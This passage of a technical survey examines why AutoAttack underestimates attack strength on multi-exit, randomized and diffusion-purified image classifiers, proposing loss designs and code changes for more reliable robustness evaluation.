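The gaps hardly change on the vision transformer and L2W-DEN, where AutoAttack is still weaker than PGD-100 by 5.9 and 20.3 points, respectively. It is even weaker than the single-step fast gradient sign method, which, with AIMER's exits, left 53.45% accuracy on the transformer and 51.48% on L2W-DEN. If one gradient step is more effective than AutoAttack, AutoAttack was probably not used properly, so neither of its figures is a useful estimate of robustness.

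### Black-box attacks or unchanged images

Xu and colleagues suspect that the black-box part of AutoAttack is responsible, because its perturbations may not carry over to exits that it didn't attack. AutoAttack's only black-box component, Square Attack, runs last and only on the images that the other three attacks failed to break.

Square Attack therefore breaks few additional images on most defended models. In *Less is more?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured the contribution of each stage on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three robust single-output models at 8/255, the two APGD attacks broke 32% to 42% of the images, and FAB and Square Attack together then broke at most two more images in any configuration. If Square Attack produces so few of the adversarial images, their failure to transfer can't cause a gap of 6 or 20 points.

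Square Attack made a large difference only on a fourth model, whose defence hides useful gradients. It raised the share of broken images on that model by about ten percentage points. L2W-DEN might resemble this model, but PGD reduced L2W-DEN's accuracy to 41.86%, so its gradients are clearly of some use.

Another reason not to blame Square Attack is that removing it would hardly make AutoAttack stronger, even though its images can look weak compared with PGD's last attempts. When Square Attack succeeds after the other attacks have failed, AutoAttack returns a perturbed image instead of the clean one. Even if the perturbation transfers badly to the other exits, it is unlikely to make them more accurate than they were on the clean image.

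The max-average results fit the return rule better. This form selects images by their mean loss, which is low for a clean original, so an image that succeeds at any exit will usually replace it. With AutoAttack, the max-average form should return fewer unchanged images than an attack that makes only one attempt. PGD doesn't benefit in this way because it never returns the original.

With PGD-100, the max-average attack was the weakest of the three older forms on four of the six networks with thresholds. With AutoAttack, it was the strongest on all six, though on some by only a fraction of a point. On RANet, it left 6.1 points more accuracy than the average attack when both used PGD-100, but 9.9 points less when both used AutoAttack. We would not expect this reversal from a poor black-box search.

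The return rule doesn't explain everything either. When L2W-DEN always answered from its last exit, a matched 20-step PGD attack left 32.84% accuracy. If AutoAttack is at least as good at fooling that exit, the max-average form should return at most about a third of the images unchanged and correctly classified. With thresholds, however, the network kept 63.12% accuracy under this attack. So on roughly 30% of the test images, AutoAttack must have fooled at least one exit while the system still gave the right answer.

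Those images suggest a mismatch with the thresholds, but PGD was run against the same thresholds and left much lower accuracy. Neither explanation shows why the gap is 20 points on L2W-DEN and almost zero on MSDNet. On the transformer, going from 20 to 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by 6.9 points when the attack targeted the last exit, but by less than 1.5 points with every other choice of exits, so that row may contain an error.

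Xu and colleagues don't say which success criterion their AutoAttack used for a set of exits, or whether they changed the library's return rule. Counting the unchanged images for each network would show how much of the gap the return rule causes. Running the same attacks with the deployed answer as the success criterion would show how much of the gap remains.

### Using mismatch as a defence

A defender can also create mismatch deliberately. NEED (Nash Equilibrium Enhanced Defense), the second method from Xu and colleagues, picks the answering exits at random. It chooses the probabilities so that accuracy stays as high as possible against an attacker who knows them:

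choose s to maximise the minimum over A of Σ over D of s(D) · M(A, D)

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve quickly. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

In the two-exit example, a defender facing the best attack can expect 40% accuracy by always using exit 1, or 42% by always using exit 2. If the defender instead picks exit 1 at random for about 27% of images and uses exit 2 for the rest, expected accuracy is 48.5% when the attacker targets exit 2 or both exits, and 56% when the attacker targets exit 1. Randomising therefore gains at least 6.5 points over always using exit 2, without any change to the network. The full method also lets the defender average several exits.

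Xu and colleagues compared NEED with single-exit networks under standard adversarial training and three variants of it, TRADES, MART and FAT. The table's figures are percentages for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Single exit, PGD-100 | NEED, PGD-100 | Single exit, AutoAttack | NEED, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.13 | 47.03 | 43.09 | 46.07 |
| TRADES | 45.48 | 45.87 | 42.06 | 47.77 |
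| MART | 42.44 | 43.90 | 38.58 | 43.58 |
| FAT | 42.73 | 43.80 | 38.03 | 43.61 |

NEED gains 0.4 to 1.5 points under PGD-100 and 3.0 to 5.7 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack, whose results would normally carry more weight, probably exaggerates the gain here because it works properly on the single-exit networks but may return unchanged images on the multi-exit ones.

Some of the improvement comes from the multi-exit network itself rather than the random choice of exit. Under 20-step PGD, a single-exit WideResNet-34-10 kept 43.78% accuracy, a multi-exit version that always answered from its last exit kept 49.37%, and NEED kept 50.78%. When the exit is fixed and the attack is matched to it, there is no mismatch to exploit, so 5.6 of the 7 points must have another cause, perhaps training several exits together. The random choice mattered more on a VGG-16 for SVHN, where accuracy was 43.35% with a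 single exit, 42.33% with the last of several exits, and 45.32% with NEED.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) showed that a poorly suited attack can make a random defence seem more robust than it is. The paper tested a defence that picks one of several separately parameterised networks at random. With ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the defence kept 61.1% accuracy under a PGD attack on the expected loss, about 15 points more than a single adversarially trained network. ARC, an attack that computes the direction towards each network's decision boundary, reduced the defence's accuracy to 40.7%, about five points below the single network.

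NEED's exits share blocks, so ARC might not have the same effect on them. But Xu and colleagues tested NEED only with attacks on the mean loss of chosen exits, including a version with EoT. The equilibrium gives no protection against other attacks, because the payoff matrix has no rows for them. A tester would have to run an attack like ARC on NEED before accepting gains of a few points.

Xu and colleagues leave open whether mismatch counts as real robustness. They argue that evaluators should reduce it as far as possible, but that a defender may fairly use it when the answering exit varies, because an attacker can't remove it then. The answer depends on what the attacker can know. If the exit is fixed, an attacker who knows the rule will attack exit 3, so the 22 extra points of accuracy that the ResNet-18 kept when PGD-100 attacked exit 2 don't count as robustness.

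Confidence thresholds don't hide the choice of exit from a white-box attacker either, because the same image always leaves at the same exit and the attacker can run the system to see which one. The exit can change as the attacker alters the image, which makes a successful perturbation harder to find, but a better search could overcome that. Any accuracy that a threshold network gains from a mismatch between the attack and the exits used may therefore disappear under a stronger attack.

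If the defender chooses the exit at random and keeps the choice secret, the attacker can't know in advance which exit will produce the output, even with full access to the parameters. The added accuracy then holds against an attacker who has one try per image, provided that the attack used to measure it was strong enough.

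## Adapting the loss and the search to several outputs

AIMER chooses which exits to attack, but that choice doesn't determine how much each exit influences the search. Averaging a loss over several exits doesn't give them equal influence. With cross-entropy, most of the gradient can come from exits that already misclassify the input. PGD and AutoAttack's APGD-CE share this weakness, so it can't explain why one beats the other. But it suggests that even PGD's lower figures overstate the robustness of multi-exit networks.

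### How averaging divides the effort

Let m_k be the margin at exit k. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at that exit is log(1 + exp(−m_k)), and the gradient of the mean loss over L exits is:

∇ₓ mean loss = −(1/L) · Σ over k of w_k · ∇ₓ m_k,  where w_k = 1 / (1 + exp(m_k))

The weight w_k is the probability that exit k gives to the wrong class. If three exits have margins of +4, 0 and −4, their weights are 0.02, 0.50 and 0.98. About two thirds of the total weight goes to the third exit, which is already wrong by a wide margin, and about 1% goes to the first, which is still clearly right.

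These weights can send a step in the wrong direction. Suppose that raising one pixel value lowers the first exit's margin at a rate of 10, raises the third exit's margin at a rate of 1 and doesn't affect the second. The weighted sum is 0.018 × 10 − 0.982 × 1, or about −0.8, so PGD lowers the pixel value. This makes the first exit more secure and pushes the third further past a boundary it has already crossed.

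The imbalance begins before any exit fails. When the exits have margins of 6, 4 and 2, the weakest gets 85% of the weight and the strongest gets 2%. The weakest exit's weight rises further as its margin falls.

Other losses divide the effort differently. The table shows how fast each loss changes as the margin falls. Only the proportions within a column matter, because PGD uses the sign of the total gradient, not its size.

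| Margin at the exit | Cross-entropy | Plain margin | Clipped margin, κ = 0 | DLR | Correct-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The plain margin gives every exit the same weight. Clipping the margin at zero, as the original Carlini-Wagner objective does with κ = 0, gives each exit a weight of 1 until the attack fools that exit and 0 afterwards. At a margin of exactly zero, the slope is undefined, and the software uses one of the two values.

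An attack on several exits has to clip each exit's margin at zero before averaging. If the margins are +4, +4 and −8, their mean is zero, so an attack that clips the mean stops while two of the three exits still classify the input correctly. Clipping each margin first gives 4, 4 and 0, so the attack keeps working to lower the first two.

DLR needs at least three classes. The DLR column uses logits for the correct class, its rival and a third class, in that order, of 6, 2 and 0 at the first exit, 4, 4 and 0 at the second, and 2, 6 and 0 at the third. It also assumes that the correct logit falls as fast as the rival's rises. Averaging the DLR loss over the exits gives the first exit, which is clearly right, and the third, which is clearly wrong, equal weight, and gives the undecided second exit about twice as much. This is better than cross-entropy, but the attack still puts weight on exits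 it has already fooled.

Because DLR does not depend on the scale of the logits, it also weights exits with small and large logits equally. With the plain margin, an exit whose logits are twice as large has twice the influence. Equal weighting helps if the tester counts each exit separately, but it is a drawback if the system averages logits, since the exit with larger logits then affects the answer more.

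A worse flaw of an averaged DLR loss is that one badly wrong exit can dominate the mean. If the correct class has a logit of 0 and the three highest wrong classes have logits of 3, 2.9 and 2.8, the loss at that exit is 3/0.2 = 15. A correct exit has a DLR loss between −1 and 0, so bringing it to the decision boundary adds at most 1. APGD can therefore raise the mean far more by moving three wrong logits closer together at one exit than by fooling another exit. APGD also returns to the point with the highest loss whenever it halves its step size, so a misleading mean affects where it searches next.

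A related problem occurs on networks with one output. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes cases in which one of the margin's two terms, the correct class's logit or its rival's, dominates the gradient and points the attack in a poor direction. The paper proposes attacking the terms separately before combining them. An average over seven exits has fourteen such terms, so there are more that could dominate.

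Switching losses during a run is a precaution that takes little extra compute. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, found that PGD did better when it alternated between losses than when it used any one of them, on all 25 single-output models they tested. Their method wasn't designed to balance exits, but alternating cross-entropy with a clipped margin would at least devote some steps to the exits that still classify the input correctly.

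### Which loss suits which success criterion

If an attack must fool every exit, the sum of the clipped margins is a natural loss, because it reaches zero only when no exit is right. Mean cross-entropy can rank an image that fools only some exits above one that fools them all. In the two-class case, an image with margins of +4, −4 and −4 has a mean loss of 2.68, while one with margins of −1, −1 and −1 has a mean loss of 1.31. Only the second image fools every exit, but an attack that keeps the image with the higher mean loss would keep the first. The sums of their clipped margins are 4 and 0, so an attack that minimizes this sum would keep the second.

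A small positive κ makes the clipped loss more stable. With κ = 0, an exit drops out of the loss as soon as it misclassifies the input, and the next step, aimed at the other exits, may make it correct again. With a value such as κ = 1, the exit stays in the loss until it is wrong by a margin of 1, so later steps are less likely to reverse the error.

When the metric is the mean of the exits' accuracies, the attack should fool as many exits as possible, and one very robust exit may not be worth attacking. The clipped margin still gives that exit full weight. The correct-class probability gives most weight to exits near the boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter a prediction. It gives little weight to exits that are confidently correct, so the attack can miss some that a longer search would fool. A tester can run both losses and, for each image, keep the perturbation that leaves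 fewer exits correct.

If the attack needs to fool only one exit, the tester attacks each exit separately, with no need for averaging, and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds.

### Giving more weight to the hardest exit

Fixed losses set the weights by formula, whereas a min-max attack adjusts them as the search goes on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, a later version of their paper on attacking four classifiers at once, pose the problem as a contest between the perturbation and the weights:

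minimise over x′, maximise over w:  Σ over k of w_k · F_k(x′) − (γ/2) · Σ over k of (w_k − 1/L)²

F_k is the margin at classifier k with a floor at −50, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Without the second term, all the weight would go to the classifier with the largest margin, and the search could jump back and forth between classifiers. The second term pulls the weights towards equality. A very large γ gives the ordinary average attack, and γ = 0 gives an attack on the worst classifier alone. Each iteration has three steps:

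1. Take one PGD step that lowers the weighted sum of the F_k.
2. Raise each weight w_k by β · (F_k − γ · (w_k − 1/L)), where β is a small step size.
3. Subtract the same amount from every weight and set negative weights to zero, choosing the amount so that the weights sum to one.

In the earlier example, the exits have margins of +4, 0 and −4. If all weights start at one third and β = 0.05, one update changes them to 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. Cross-entropy would give the same exits shares of about 0.01, 0.33 and 0.65. The update adds almost no computation, because a single run through a multi-exit network already gives the margin at every exit.

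Wang and colleagues compared this attack with simpler ways of setting the weights. The table shows the percentage of images on which each attack fooled all four classifiers, with budgets of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

| Weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.17 | 73.29 |
| Equal, with margins clipped at a threshold of 40 | 71.54 | 77.82 |
| Fixed at the average final weights of the min-max attack | 77.84 | 81.04 |
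| Min-max | 90.16 | 84.36 |

Part of the gain comes from changing the weights during the search, since starting with good weights and keeping them fixed worked less well. The clipping threshold of 40 is much looser than κ = 0, so the second row doesn't show how well a tight clip would work.

On CIFAR-10, the min-max attack also lowered the classifiers' mean accuracy, from 7.8% to 4.8%. But it can raise the mean when some targets are very hard to fool. In the earlier test, where each group of images shared one perturbation, it fooled the classifier on more whole groups but fewer individual images. The min-max attack therefore suits the all-exits criterion but is risky when the table reports the exits' mean accuracy.

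The four classifiers had different architectures and shared no parameters. Exits share blocks, so their gradients probably align more often, and the gain from reweighting may be smaller.

### Reweighting when the outputs form one answer

The min-max attack tries to fool every classifier, which is more than a tester needs if the system averages their outputs. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) studied defences that combine several separately parameterised sub-models, and found that an attack can fool the combination while most of the sub-models are still right. This can happen because one sub-model that is wrong by a large amount can outweigh several that are barely right. An attack can also fool most of the sub-models and leave the combined answer correct.

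They give two reasons why standard attacks overestimate the robustness of such ensembles. Many ensembles average softmax probabilities, which hardly change when a sub-model is very confident, so the gradient almost disappears. The defences also train the sub-models to have different gradients, which partly cancel when an attacker adds them up.

MORA, short for model-reweighing attack, changes each sub-model's weight at every step according to how easy that sub-model is to attack. It measures this by how much a change in the sub-model's output would change the ensemble's output. For ensembles that sum logits, MORA gives a sub-model a weight of 1 until the attack fools it and 0 afterwards, as a clipped margin does. Pushing a fooled sub-model further can still help fool the average, so a tester should also attack the summed logits without this cut-off.

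MORA reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defences to 0% or close to it, with perturbation budgets of just 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Those defences relied on making sub-models disagree rather than on adversarial training. On adversarially trained ensembles, MORA's advantage over other attacks was mostly small. The networks in which attack strength reversed were also adversarially trained, so reweighting alone is unlikely to lower their accuracy by 20 points.

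Better searches also gain little on the strongest single-output defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined up to 17 attacks against top-ranked CIFAR-10 models, and the result was less than one percentage point away from that of a single strong attack.

*DASH* (2026) learns weights for attacks instead of outputs, setting how much each of several base attacks contributes at each stage of a search. AIMER is the closest recent method for exits, but it fixes its choice before the search begins.

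Adding information from exits that don't give the answer doesn't reliably strengthen an attack. Xu and colleagues tried LAFIT, an attack that also uses features from an intermediate layer, and let AIMER choose the exits. LAFIT was weaker than the simpler PGD-100 with AIMER on all three networks, leaving accuracy 2.1 points higher on the ResNet-18, 9.2 points higher on MSDNet and 0.9 points higher on the vision transformer.

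### Meeting two conditions at once

When a network uses confidence thresholds, an attacker who wants a wrong answer from exit 3 must make that exit misclassify the image and also keep exits 1 and 2 from answering first. Attackers face the same kind of problem when a classifier has a detector that rejects suspicious images, because the image must be misclassified without triggering the detector.

The usual approach adds the two losses with a fixed weight λ. According to *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021), this often leads to "perturbation waste", in which the attack uses up its budget on a condition it has already met while the other remains unmet. In addition, a value of λ that works well at the start of the search may work badly at the end.

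Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one condition at a time. Each step affects only the classifier's loss if the classifier doesn't yet give the chosen wrong class, and only the detector's loss if it does.

The steps can undo each other when the two gradients point in opposite directions. The second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the conflicting part. If v is the direction that helps with the unmet condition and u the direction that helps with the other, the attack moves along:

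v′ = v − (v · u / ‖u‖²) · u

Suppose an image has two values, moving it along v = (1, 2) makes exit 3 wrong, and moving it along u = (−1, 0) lowers exit 1's confidence. Moving along v would raise exit 1's confidence. The formula gives v′ = (0, 2), which still helps fool exit 3 and, for a small enough step, leaves exit 1's confidence unchanged.

Signed steps can destroy this property. The direction (3, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 3), but taking its signs gives (1, −1), which points partly against (1, 3). The published update uses the gradient itself, so a tester who adds the method to PGD for the L-infinity norm should also use the unsigned gradient and then clip the result to the budget.

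Bryniarski and colleagues tested the attacks on four detectors. The table shows the percentage of attempts that produced a chosen wrong class and passed the detector. The budget was 0.01, and each detector wrongly rejected 5% of clean images.

| Detector | Originally reported | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13 | 83.0 | 37.4 |
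| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Steganalysis | 3 | not run | 98.8 |

With a budget of 0.031, every attack they ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. The steganalysis result comes from their own version of the detector, with smooth approximations in place of steps that have no gradient. Neither the orthogonal nor the selective attack was always better, and on Dense Layer Analysis the orthogonal attack did less than half as well as the selective one. They warn against using the technique without understanding the defence. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) later used the technique, restating the orthogonal update and training detectors adversarially.

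### Fixed, averaged and random exits

Attacking a system that always answers from exit k requires no special loss. The tester wraps the network in a function that returns only exit k's logits and runs standard AutoAttack on that function. AutoAttack's four attacks then work as they would on a single-output classifier. In the anytime setting, the tester repeats this for each exit.

For a system that averages logits, the wrapper returns the mean logits, and the attack raises the loss of that mean, which differs from raising the mean of the losses. In the earlier example, two exits favour different wrong classes for a cat photograph. The logits for cat, dog and frog are 2, 3 and 0 at exit 1, and 2, 0 and 3 at exit 2. Suppose a second perturbation of the photograph gives 2, 2.2 and 0 at both exits.

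| Perturbation | Mean of the exits' losses | Loss of the mean logits | Deployed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.35 | 0.79 | cat |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.86 | dog |

The average attack would keep the first perturbation, which leaves the system's answer correct, while an attack on the mean logits would keep the second, which makes the answer wrong.

Targeted attacks help here because they push all the exits towards the same wrong class, and they also help on networks with one output. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that 20 steps of PGD fooled a CIFAR-10 model on 49.13% of images with the ordinary CW loss and on 51.36% when the attack tried each wrong class in turn. They also found that the plain margin worked better than DLR's rescaled version, so both are worth running.

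If the system averages probabilities, the wrapper can return the logarithm of the mean probabilities, because softmax recovers those probabilities from it. For majority votes, Yu and colleagues replace each vote with a softmax of the logits divided by 0.1. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the highest class gets more than 99.99% of this softened vote, but the attack still has a gradient to use.

Defences that average many outputs can look robust until someone attacks them this way. One such defence combines predictions from a model's intermediate layers at several noisy image resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used standard adaptive techniques to reduce its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024).

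If the system picks exit k at random with probability p_k, the attack should lower the expected accuracy, which for a single image is the sum of p_k over the exits that are still right. A suitable loss is the negative of the expected probability of the correct class:

loss = −Σ over k of p_k · P_k(y)

P_k(y) is the probability that exit k gives to the correct class. A loss built from these probabilities follows the expected accuracy more closely than mean cross-entropy, because a single exit can't contribute more than p_k, however wrong it is. Because the gradient is tiny when all exits are confident, the tester should also run the weighted cross-entropy loss and keep the image with the lower expected accuracy.

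*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) shows how much the loss can matter when a defence picks a classifier at random. An earlier defence that picked one of two classifiers this way kept 60.72% accuracy under its designers' own attack, but 37.37% under an attack that combined the classifiers' probabilities. A single model with the same architecture and standard adversarial training kept 45.08% under 20 steps of PGD, so the defence had probably made the system less robust.

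### Exits chosen by confidence threshold

The procedure in this part is a proposal, not a published method. Exit k gives a wrong answer only when no earlier exit is confident enough to answer, exit k is confident enough to answer, and its prediction is wrong. The last exit needs no minimum confidence. Since every wrong answer comes from some exit, a tester can search for each exit's failure separately, and together these searches cover every way the system can fail.

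Let q_i be the highest probability at exit i, τ_i its threshold, and P_k(t) the probability that exit k gives to a wrong class t. The function a(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) converts probabilities to a scale on which gradients don't vanish as quickly. The attack on exit k lowers:

J_k(x′) = Σ over i < k of max(0, a(q_i) − a(τ_i)) + max(0, a(τ_k) − a(P_k(t)))

The first part measures how far the earlier exits are above their thresholds, and the second measures how far exit k is from being confidently wrong. Each term becomes zero once the image meets its condition, so the attack works only on the conditions not yet met. For the last exit, the clipped margin replaces the second part. If a threshold is 0.5 or lower, another class might still score higher than t, so the tester should also add exit k's clipped margin in that case.

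1. Run the complete system on the clean image. If its answer is wrong, count the image as misclassified and go on to the next one.
2. Calculate J_k on the clean image for each exit k and several likely wrong classes t, and start with the lowest value.
3. Lower J_k with PGD or APGD. After each step, run the complete system and save the image if its answer is wrong, whichever exit gave the answer.
4. If the search fails, go on to the next combination of exit and class. The image counts as robust only if all of them fail.

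The perturbed cat photograph from the first section shows why it helps to consider each exit. With thresholds of 0.75, exit 1's confidence is below the threshold, exit 2 outputs "cat" with a confidence of 0.80, and exit 3 would output "dog" if the image reached it. For the wrong class "dog", J₁ is about 1.1, J₂ is 3.0 and J₃ is 0.3. The shortest route to a "dog" output is to lower exit 2's confidence from 0.80 to 0.75, so that the image continues to exit 3, even if exit 2 still predicts "cat". An average attack with cross-entropy would give exit 2 only about 13% of the weight, because exits 1 and 3 are already wrong.

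Attackers can keep early exits from answering, at least on some networks. DeepSloth, the slowdown attack mentioned earlier, caused a 90% to 100% drop in a measure of how much computation early exits save, according to Gu and colleagues. With full access to the model, it also lowered accuracy by 75% to 99%. Adversarially trained exits may be more resistant.

The conditions can conflict because the exits share blocks. A change that makes exit 3 confidently wrong may also make exit 2 more confident in the right answer. If J_k stops falling while one of its terms is still positive, the tester can switch to selective or orthogonal steps.

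Other stopping rules need different loss terms. If the network stops when an exit's entropy is below a threshold, the term for each early exit becomes the amount by which its entropy falls below that threshold. Some language models stop when several exits in a row agree. The SAME attack, described in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, delays these models by making consecutive exits disagree. An attack on accuracy would instead have to make enough consecutive exits agree on a wrong class before they agree on the right one.

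The main drawback is the number of searches, which can reach 15 per image with five exits and three wrong classes. Most vulnerable images should need fewer because the attack stops at the first success. The advantage is that the tester can choose a different target for each image, while AIMER uses one strategy for the whole test set.

### The change AutoAttack needs

For fixed and averaged exits, a wrapper that returns one vector of logits is enough to run the attack. The other exit rules require changing the attack's code, because the loss that guides the search no longer matches the test for success.

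The tester should write one function that takes an image, runs the network with its inference rule and returns the deployed answer. The code should call this function instead of taking the highest logit when it selects the images that still need attacking, checks a new attempt and calculates the final accuracy. With the same function in all three places, Croce and Hein's rule that an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds applies to the deployed answer, and AutoAttack can't do worse than its components.

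Each search also needs its own loss function. APGD can use J_k or the expected probability directly, and Square Attack can keep a random square if it improves that same value. FAB is harder to adapt because it searches for the boundary between two logits, and the answer can change abruptly when the exit changes. A tester can run FAB on each exit's logits separately and then check the resulting images with the deployed-answer function.

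The code should also return a useful image when an attack fails. If only the deployed answer matters, it can return the clean image, as on a single-output network. If the results table also lists each exit's accuracy or the mean across exits, the code should return the attempt that leaves the fewest exits correct. If the network chooses its exit at random, the code should return the attempt with the lowest expected accuracy, because an attack can lower expected accuracy without making every exit wrong.

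The same function can check that each returned image is within the budget. Zhang and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their results because a bug had made the perturbations ten times larger than the defence allowed.

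## Other defences on which AutoAttack loses its usual lead

AutoAttack also trails other attacks on some defences without early exits, including systems that clean an image with a random process before classifying it, classifiers that combine predictions from many layers, and ensembles that pick one model at random. On CIFAR-10, later attacks lowered the reported accuracy of each kind by at least 20 percentage points, though the reasons differ.

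### Purifying images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, usually in order to generate new ones. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used one as a defence called DiffPure. The system adds random noise to the incoming image, removes it in many small steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's perturbation. With ᾱ as a number between 0 and 1 that sets the noise level, the noisy image is:

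noisy image = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

DiffPure also adds fresh noise as it denoises, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. AutoAttack's version for such classifiers, *rand*, runs APGD with cross-entropy and with the untargeted DLR loss, and uses EoT to average each gradient over several random draws. The DiffPure paper reports the lower of the results from *rand* and the standard version, 70.64% on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists two later estimates, 46.84% and 45.83%.

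Much of that fall came from better gradients. Backpropagating through all of DiffPure's denoising steps takes too much memory, so the original tests used the adjoint method, which relies on a numerical solver to avoid storing the intermediate results. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead made the perturbations by backpropagating through a shorter denoising process, with steps five times as large, and then tested them on the full defence. Under PGD with EoT, accuracy fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84%. The approximation has to be fairly close, because with steps 25 times as large, accuracy was still 62.93%.

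They also tested a variant with deterministic denoising, which was short enough for exact backpropagation. Accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with exact gradients.

Poor gradients weaken AutoAttack as well as PGD, so they don't explain why one attack is stronger than the other. Lee and Kim therefore ran both attacks with the better gradients on 512 CIFAR-10 images. ADP is a related purifier that takes at most eight steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

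| Defence | Budget | PGD with EoT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | L-infinity, 8/255 | 46.84 | 63.60 |
| ADP | L-infinity, 8/255 | 33.48 | 59.53 |
| DiffPure | L2, 0.5 | 79.45 | 81.70 |
| ADP | L2, 0.5 | 73.32 | 79.57 |

PGD had an advantage in the comparison because it ran for 200 steps, compared with 100 for AutoAttack. In a separate test, the gap between the two attacks grew as Lee and Kim added more noise to the defence, which suggests that randomness partly caused it.

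### AutoAttack's single check

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found a flaw in how AutoAttack selects images. AutoAttack counts an image as broken after a single misclassification. That is enough for a deterministic classifier, but a randomized classifier may have misclassified the image by chance.

Suppose a system misclassifies a perturbed image on 20% of random noise draws. If AutoAttack checks five such versions of the image during its search, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. After a wrong answer, AutoAttack counts the image as broken and its remaining attacks skip it. When the tester scores the perturbed image with fresh noise, the system will probably classify it correctly. PGD keeps raising the loss and may end with an image that the system misclassifies on most draws.

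Liu and colleagues changed the code to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. They tested DiffPure and two similar purifiers. The one based on DDPM adds noise at every denoising step, while the one based on DDIM adds noise only at the start. PGD used 20 steps with ten draws per step. All figures are percentage accuracies at 8/255.

| Purifier | Original AutoAttack | Corrected AutoAttack | PGD with EoT |
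|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11 | 56.25 | 55.96 |
| DDPM | 57.81 | 46.88 | 47.27 |
| DDIM | 50.20 | 40.62 | 42.19 |

PGD led the original AutoAttack by 6 to 11 points. After the correction, the two attacks were within 1.6 points of each other, and AutoAttack was ahead on two of the three purifiers.

The PGD figures above come from the paper's main results. Its table on the corrected AutoAttack instead lists 48.63% and 44.73% for the last two purifiers. Both these numbers and the L2 figures are identical to the corrected AutoAttack's results on fine-tuned versions of the same purifiers, so they are probably copying errors. Either set supports the same conclusion.

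Even with the correction, AutoAttack may remain weaker than a longer PGD run. PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.93%, about seven percentage points lower than the corrected AutoAttack did.

*ADBM* (2024) suggests that randomness may disrupt AutoAttack's automatic step-size adjustment. If noise made every comparison a coin toss, only about half the steps would appear to raise the loss. APGD requires 75%, so it would halve the step size at most checkpoints. After eight halvings, a step of 16/255 would be about 0.06/255, too small to make much progress. The real effect should be weaker because averaging over draws removes some of the noise.

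*ADBM* also tested the Carlini-Wagner attack with EoT, and PGD was significantly stronger. Like FAB, the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for an image just across the decision boundary, an approach that works poorly against randomized classifiers. On a purifier that Lee and Kim designed, accuracy under FAB was 89.18%.

Counting every wrong answer as a success can also make a random defence look weaker than it is. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran 100 steps of PGD against a purifier with only nine diffusion steps and checked the prediction after each one. Only 14.1% of images were classified correctly every time. But if the system misclassifies an unperturbed image on 5% of draws, it has a 99.4% chance of misclassifying that image at least once in 100 checks. The 14.1% figure is therefore closer to the accuracy against an attacker with 100 tries than against one with a single try.

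### How much of a purifier's robustness depends on secret noise

Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use. On the DDPM purifier, PGD with EoT left 47.27% accuracy when the attacker didn't know the noise. Accuracy fell to 45.41% when the attacker knew only the initial noise, 35.25% when it knew only the noise added during denoising, and 16.80% when it knew both.

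Much of the defence's robustness therefore depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise, for example by learning the random number generator's seed. Still, some of the protection is real rather than a failure of measurement. When Liu and colleagues searched for one perturbation that worked against 128 known sets of noise, the loss rose much less than it did for a single set. Perturbations that work well for one set often transfer poorly to others.

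The choice of attack can also change which kind of defence looks better. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that adversarially trained classifiers did better than purifiers under PGD with EoT but worse under AutoAttack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) mainly tests purification with 200 steps of PGD, using 20 draws and exact gradients, but still uses AutoAttack to compare its method with adversarial training.

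Attacks that limit changes to the image in a different way can do more damage. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a DiffPure variant under DiffBreak, which makes smooth, low-frequency changes that are hard for a diffusion model to remove. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than the change to each pixel value, so this result isn't comparable with accuracies at 8/255. *TARO* used only 64 images because the attack takes a lot of computation.

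### Combining predictions from intermediate layers

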